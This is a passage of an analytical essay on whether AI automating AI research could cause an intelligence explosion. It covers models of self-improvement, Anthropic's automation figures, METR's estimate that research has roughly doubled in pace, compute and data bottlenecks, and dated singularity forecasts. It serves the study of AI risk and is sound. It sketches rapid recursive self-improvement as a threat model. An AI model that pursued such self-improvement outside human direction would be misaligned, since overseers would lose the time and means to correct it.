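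The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with self-improvement that fades.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In that period, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software improvements cut the compute needed to train language models by about two-thirds a year. Weighting computing power at two-thirds and staff at one-third, roughly as OpenAI divides its research budget, gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for a shortage of chips would then divide all their estimates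 by three, leaving them all below 1.

The estimates may be too high or too low, for several reasons. Computing power and software improved together during the years the data cover, which probably makes r look too high. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Attributing all of that gain to software exaggerates what software could achieve if the stock of chips stopped growing.

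Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, so they miss improvements to later training and to the tools that systems use. The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research, which the company often uses. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r.

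Paper counts could understate or overstate the research that went into language models. These models commonly use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision. A count of language papers misses such contributions, while a broader count would include a lot of research unrelated to language models.

It is also unclear how many extra researchers a given improvement in thinking equals. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would arguably change little. Chan and colleagues suggest that a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would add more to the workforce than the standard model assumes. But if we treated intelligence as the output as well as the input, r could fall, because intelligence has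 plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

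Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. That share depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

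All these estimates also apply the model far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Jones designed it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The model sets no limit on parallel research, so it implies that an unlimited workforce would make unlimited progress at once. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

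### An implausible value of λ

The λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example exceeds the maximum of 1 that Jones assumes and that Ord and Tadepalli both keep. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so people on large teams would each have to be much more productive than people on small ones. Nobody in this debate argues that AI research works like that, though a few fields might for a while.

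Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They explain that they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. This is plausible, because they had only an average rate of software progress for each field. Comparing that rate with the growth in research effort constrains λ/β, but many pairs of exponents with the same ratio would fit about equally well.

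If both exponents are too large by the same factor, the error doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because that depends only on their ratio. It does affect how fast progress accelerates, because the growth rate rises with A^(λ−β) and correcting the error shrinks the difference between the exponents. In every row of the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the first three rows have the same r.

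| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | never |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 123% | never |

With the largest λ that Jones allows, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years. If researchers get in each other's way much more than that λ implies, it takes over three and a half years. The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how the model works, even if one is confident that r is about 1.4.

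### Improvement comes in rounds

In the model so far, improvement is continuous, and each small advance goes straight back into research. Ord objects that AI systems improve in rounds. Someone has to design a change, build it into a system and put that system to work before the next round can benefit. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, there can be no finite-time singularity, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The equation dA/dt = A², for example, takes A from 1 to infinity in a single year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite.

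For a singularity, the rounds have to get shorter. Ord's example is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Each time they double the speed of computers, they think twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

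In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research (β = 0), but Moore's law has taken increasing research effort to sustain.

Suppose we accept Solomonoff's assumption anyway, but no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed is still finite at the end of the fourth year, when computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on growth is only exponential, but speed doubles every month instead of every two years. By the end of the fifth year, computers are more than 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

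The minimum generation time removes the singularity and caps the speed of the process. If each generation took at least six months, the same process would never run more than four times faster than it did at the start.

Ord proves a general result about when such a process has a finite-time singularity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition after the ancient puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. A must also eventually pass every limit as the rounds go on. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the Zeno condition. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten years. If they shrink only slightly faster, with the nth round lasting 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

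Once the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly affects whether a singularity occurs. Ord compares a process with enormous gains, whose nth round lasts 1/n years, with one whose nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process leads to a singularity. But that singularity takes about a century to arrive, and by then the first process will have been unimaginably far ahead for decades. Whether a process leads to a singularity is therefore a poor guide to whether people should worry about it more than another.

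Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round of self-improvement brings larger gains than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Growth is then faster than exponential but does not reach a singularity.

The same correction applies to the 17-month example, whose ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Suppose instead that improvement comes in fixed three-month rounds, a length that Chan and colleagues say training runs can now reach. If the first round matches today's pace and the percentage gain per round grows with A^0.39, as in the original example, the gain per round is nearly ten times its starting size after 21 months and about 20 times after 24 months. The singularity at 19 months disappears, but the tenfold speed-up arrives only about four months later than in the original example.

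*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, an improvement to AI makes later research more productive after a delay. The effects grow with each round if a number like an epidemic's reproduction number is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. More researchers or chips can speed up growth, but only to a limit. If the number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effects can at most double every six months, however much effort a company puts in. Faster growth requires a shorter delay or a higher number.

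Burtsev also shows that self-improvement could take off across the industry even if it would fade within any single company. Suppose an improvement at one laboratory leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at that laboratory and 0.5 times as large at its only rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effects in return. Each laboratory alone would be below the threshold of 1, but together they are at 1.2. Someone estimating r from one company's records could miss this.

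### From human pace to a plateau

A finite-time singularity requires generation times that approach zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as a system rewriting its scaffold, the code that feeds it instructions and lets it use tools. But such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Designing a better pre-training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops without bringing any of them close to zero.

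In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider systems that keep cutting the time needed to train their successors. As Ord notes, they don't suggest that this could go on forever.

Ord finds a different path more plausible. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the rounds of improvement get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. This ends when the rounds can't get any shorter. If each round still improves the systems by about the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a machine pace. Finally, the systems approach some ceiling and progress levels off.

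Self-improvement could be explosive for a time and then fade. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually, because AI will run into computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. In Burtsev's model, too, progress becomes harder as a given approach to AI nears its limits, until each gain no longer leads to another as large, though a scientific breakthrough could move those limits.

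How high the limit on software efficiency is matters more than whether a limit exists. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient after AI automates AI research, which it equates to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. These figures are assumptions for a simulation, and nobody has measured the true limit. But the tenfold speed-up in the 17-month example needs only a 370-fold gain, far below even the low end of the range. At ten times the recent pace, AI would make 6 to 16 years of progress in roughly 7 to 19 months.

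It will be hard to tell from the data which path AI is on. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. In the standard model such a rise would point to a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, without ever reaching a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the process behaves as intelligence keeps rising, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question without strong assumptions. Burtsev adds that extra money and chips can also produce fast progress, so speed alone doesn't prove self-amplification, and that a process that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for later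 training by reinforcement learning. This would at least show how close the rounds are to their minimum length.

Progress can be dangerously fast without a singularity, or even a growth rate that keeps rising. In Ord's simplest case, AI research becomes ten times faster and stays at that speed, so researchers have six months to solve a safety problem they would otherwise have had five years to solve.

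## How far AI research is automated, and what could hold it back

AI progress can accelerate once AI systems supply enough of the research labour. AI companies have published many figures on how much of that labour AI now supplies. There are fewer figures on how much this speeds up the research, and these matter more to the argument about an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the work AI does

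AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

An eightfold rise in code output doesn't mean that research goes eight times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a post about this figure, and one reader worked through a simple case. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every piece of code needs its share of the other work. If AI then writes the code instantly, engineers can do twice as much of the other work, so useful code output can at most double. An eightfold rise means that at least one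 of these assumptions is wrong. Perhaps coding took up far more than half the time, AI speeds up the other work too, or much of the extra code has little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute his own estimate of the effect on research.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

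Raj puts the starting point at less than 1 per cent in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1 per cent in March. Both can be right, and the rise is steep either way. But Anthropic calls the index a prototype and based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. A percentage of "work" also depends on how one divides research into tasks and weights them.

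Chan and colleagues quote vaguer accounts, without percentages, from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reports that staff in nearly all parts of the company use AI, and that agents able to run code help train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or thinking up research ideas, though how much they use it depends on the task.

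How companies allocate their chips may be better evidence, because chips are scarce and a company loses money if it misjudges their value. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, although they have no figure for the share before or after. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how research budgets are split between capital and people, partly because benchmark scores may not reflect real-world automation.

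AI's record at doing research by itself is mixed. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues report that they found a range of weaknesses in both research taste and execution. However, four attempts are a tiny sample, and Chan and colleagues note that another automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

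AI does best on tasks where success can be measured numerically. Current systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, according to the system cards (the technical reports companies publish with new models) that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed. These systems often fail at complex debugging. Their judgement may also be improving. Anthropic compared its systems' decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of its human researchers, and by April 2026 the Claude Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

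### Whether research has sped up

The best outside estimate, by METR, is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR compared the pace in October 2026 with that between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered only well-specified tasks. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

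METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. On that estimate, AI would have added about 0.7 times the old pace, out of a total increase of 0.9 times.

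The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. However, METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than those Anthropic published shortly before. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that research sped up between the two reports. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public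 models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

METR's figure may exaggerate the real improvement because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's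 researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a May review, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind.

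Even if Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, that doesn't show the acceleration can sustain itself, because AI companies' staff and chips were growing quickly throughout the period. METR found that training compute grew no faster than before, but this doesn't show that progress would have sped up if compute hadn't grown at all. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues addresses whether it would have.

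### The 15 per cent threshold

They ask how much an improvement in AI adds to research, and whether that is enough to produce another improvement of the same size. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research effort) × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1.

The calculation uses an older estimate that software efficiency triples every year. It also assumes that research effort has tripled every year, since staff and computing power have both grown at about that rate. Each tripling of effort has therefore come with one tripling of efficiency, so the returns to research effort are 1.

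Next they estimate how better software affects ECI scores, assuming that tripling software efficiency has the same effect as tripling training compute. Across models, tripling training compute is associated with a gain of about 7.1 points.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 7.1 points must triple research effort again, so each point has to raise effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. (The figure is nearer 17 per cent if compounded point by point, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.) If each point adds less, effort doesn't triple, the next gain in efficiency is smaller, and progress slows unless people or chips are added from outside.

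To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no productivity gain in early 2025, because studies had not clearly shown one. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To meet the 15 per cent threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

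Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't currently strong enough. They call the calculation very rough, and changing one input is enough to reverse the result. Their review of the data includes a newer estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the returns to effort are about 2.1, and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

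The threshold could also be too low. Research effort may be growing fivefold a year, perhaps because companies now spend so much on running AI researchers. If so, and if software still improves threefold a year, each point would have to add about 23 per cent.

The 9 per cent estimate is no more reliable. It rests on the kind of survey that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is about 4 per cent. The estimate also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the benchmark score of a different model, Opus 4.8. In addition, the survey measures how much faster people work, but research effort also includes the computing power for experiments. If people account for a third of research inputs and AI makes only that third four times as productive, each point adds about 3 per cent.

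But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the return on the next point matters more. If the first ten points doubled productivity and the last six doubled it again, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the return would have risen from 7 per cent per point to 12. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's Slack polls also suggest a rising return. They should probably not be taken literally, but the doubling of productivity they report since Mythos 5 would put the return above the threshold if the newest internal model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

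The paper suggests another way to estimate the return, which doesn't depend on surveys. An additional ECI point makes each AI researcher more useful, and an older study of the trade-off between training and running AI systems implies that this gain is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same system. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. At 35 per cent, AI labour would have to take up about half the budget before the loop could sustain itself, while at 16 per cent even the entire budget would fall just short. No company has published this share. If one did, outsiders could narrow the uncertainty considerably.

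### What one slow step does to the whole

Bottlenecks limit how much these gains speed up a whole project. Even if AI did 90 per cent of a project instantly, the other 10 per cent would limit the overall speed-up to ten times, as in the ten-hour job described earlier. If AI's share took any time at all, the speed-up would be smaller.

The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

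where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 on coding and analysis and 10 waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days and the overall speed-up is only 5.3. At a hundred times faster it is 9.2, so the last tenfold improvement in AI has not even doubled the pace.

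This could reconcile Anthropic's figures. If staff were 12 times as fast at 45 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, research would be 1.7 times as fast overall, which is about the speed-up METR attributes to AI. Anthropic has run into the same problem with its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

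The formula doesn't determine whether p stays fixed. A company with a bottleneck has good reason to work on it, and may be able to use AI to do so.

### Chips for experiments and training

Experiments take up most of the computing power that companies use for research. In 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training runs of its products, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

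If a company's chips can run 100 useful experiments a month, replacing a thousand human researchers with a million automated ones won't raise that number unless the company also gets more chips. The larger workforce might choose better experiments and learn more from each result. Whether that makes up for the limited number of experiments depends on how well reasoning can replace them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to measure how far computing power limits AI research, using changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Their two methods gave conflicting results. From the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The data don't rule one out if small experiments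 remain informative.

Nobody knows which is true. Some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so small experiments can mislead. But researchers already predict some results from very small experiments, and a large automated workforce might find better ways to do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

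Better algorithms may also need more compute to be of any use. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study the same paper discusses, found that software progress in pre-training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme equation,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough chips to take advantage of it. If reality were anything like this, automated researchers could make brilliant discoveries and capability would still stop rising until someone built more data centres.

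In practice, the stock of chips can grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This feedback loop is already operating, but it is slower than improving software and depends on power, money and public consent. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

METR saw no evidence that a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. This finding carries some weight because Anthropic showed METR so much. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and says it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the public report.

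### Data and feedback

AI companies have relied on text from the internet and examples written by people to train their systems. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

The usual reply is that AI can make its own data. In mathematics and coding, a system can attempt a problem many times, check which attempts succeed, and learn from the results. Much AI research has the same advantage, because an automated researcher can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology mostly doesn't, because someone has to run the experiment and wait for cells to grow.

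So a lack of data might not stop the loop, but it could limit what the loop improves. AI would then become superhuman at optimising software but improve slowly at everything that is hard to check, which is the narrow acceleration mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

Researchers disagree about how much progress comes from data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of pre-training data. Others find that most new algorithms let systems get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage less of a problem. Even if Millidge is right, AI might be able to help. Filtering a dataset is largely a one-off gain, but companies can keep building new training exercises, and AI systems could design some of them.

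### Messy research

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the language model Tülu 3, argued that there are obstacles that could slow an intelligence explosion. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which automation makes AI research many times faster within a few years.

Lambert argues that AI systems surpassed people by the widest margins in closed worlds such as the game of Go, where the rules are fixed and the winner is obvious. In AI research, by contrast, people look through the data, build up intuitions and sometimes stake a large training run on little more than a feeling. In his own work, for example, a small dataset meant to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, a result nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He expects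 AI to be good at quick trial and error that makes a model a bit better, but not at having the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3.

Lambert is also unimpressed by rapidly rising benchmark scores because, he says, companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the test questions. If he is right, this is another reason to discount the index METR used. Finally, he doubts that companies short of chips would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute when they could use it for improvements they already know how to make.

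A reader who thinks a software-driven explosion likely answered at length in the comments at Interconnects. *AI 2027* doesn't assume that coding is all there is to research, the reader pointed out. Its authors give superhuman coders a fivefold speed-up, and reach 25-fold only with systems that match the best human researchers at the whole job, including the messy parts. They also suppose that people without AI's help would need about five years to get from one to the other. (The reader thought even fivefold too optimistic, and expected about threefold.)

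The reader suggested that AI could learn research judgement by being trained to predict the results of training runs, or by being rewarded when one of its ideas improves a small model. The reader also thought Lambert's argument about money assumed its conclusion. At the time, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance was falling 9- to 40-fold a year. If automated researchers could make it fall much faster, they would save more compute than they used.

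Lambert replied that he thought large gains in research speed came from compute, not ability. This is the main point of disagreement, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle it. If Lambert is right, better researchers will make little difference without more chips.

Evidence from 2026 counts against part of Lambert's case. He predicted that progress would be substantial but "not be an obvious acceleration", and METR has since found an acceleration that it doesn't attribute to training compute. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for AI coding suggests that companies will give automated workers a lot of chips once they find them useful. But Lambert also predicted that people and AI would do research together for some years, which is how METR describes work at Anthropic. METR's report doesn't show that AI can have the ideas he was talking about. According to McCandlish's summary, it concludes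 that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### When some tasks stay hard

If Lambert is right that some parts of research will remain hard to automate for years, progress could come in spurts. In another model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, training depends on two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero halves the total, and the gains end there unless AI learns to improve the other. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

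In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analysed what happens when automation keeps advancing. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even with some tasks not yet automated.

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI hasn't taken over always limits how much it can speed up research, but that limit rises as AI takes over more. If AI starts with 90 per cent of the work and takes over half of the remainder each year, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to 20 times after one year and 40 times after two. If automation stalls at 90 per cent, the maximum stays at ten times.

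The result is about what is possible in a model that allows for improvements to hardware as well as software, so it gives less support to an explosion that relies on software alone. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard, or how much they would slow everything else down.

### Training runs that take months

Large training runs currently last three months or more, and a company can't fully learn from one until it ends. This limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, however clever the researchers are.

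One way around this is to keep improving the same model after its main training, which takes less time than starting again. Another is to use better algorithms to finish sooner. If software efficiency triples, a company can reach last year's level of capability in one month of training instead of three. But if it stops after a month, its new model is no better than the last. Companies in a race may well prefer to train for the full three months and get a better model, which doesn't shorten the cycle.

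Developers can also overlap their training runs. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to METR's account in The Indian Express. The researchers may have started one run before they had learned anything from the last, so each generation could have taken longer than the month or two between completions. Self-improvement gets faster only if each new model contributes to the design of the next, and the completion dates don't show whether that happened.

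## Forecasts with dates, and how they have fared

Forecasters date the singularity, or a step towards it, by extending a trend, modelling how AI could speed up AI research, or asking people. Their dates range from the twentieth century to 2116. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the pace of AI progress, but much of it exists because they are forecasting different events.

### Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's 2045

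I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they didn't. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993 and predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew such claims had a poor record, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making them for thirty years. To avoid a date that kept receding, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

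Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the hardware might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware improvement to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work.

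That levelling off didn't happen, at least in the number of transistors on a chip. But the thirty years ran out in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in Vinge's sense. He missed his headline date, though his outer limit of 2030 has yet to pass.

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential growth in computing power per dollar. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. He put the singularity in 2045, the year in which he expected newly created machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel.

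Neither date has arrived. People will probably disagree about whether the first forecast came true, since the test can be easy or very hard depending on the judges and the time they have. The second forecast isn't of a finite-time singularity. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log(A), in which growth is faster than exponential but A never becomes infinite, and that he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. We can at best use a hardware trend to predict how much computing people will be able to afford in 2045, so Kurzweil needs a separate argument to show that this computing will produce intelligence.

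### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts extend a trend in what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, (t/h)^b must be a quarter. If b is 0.85, the 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 per cent one. Both horizons use human working time to measure task difficulty, so a system with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in minutes.

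In May 2026 METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The best figure a few weeks earlier was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used this trend to forecast when what it calls an automated coder will arrive. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon doubles every four months and that an automated coder requires an 80 per cent horizon of one year.

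A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from the Mythos figure. At four months each, the doublings would take 37 months and end in June 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028, largely because his model allows each doubling to take less time than the last. If each took 10 per cent less time, for example, the doublings would take about 25 months and end in June 2028.

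The forecast date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. In this example, that assumption makes the horizon infinite after 40 months, so any requirement is met by September 2029. Requiring three working years instead of one would delay the date by six months if doubling times stayed constant, but by only about two months if they shrank. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called this dependence a huge weakness of the method, because people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards and so get vastly different dates. It added that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

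The measure is also limited to tasks that take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current set to estimate longer horizons. If horizons doubled every four months from May 2026, even the 80 per cent horizon would reach 16 hours in early 2027.

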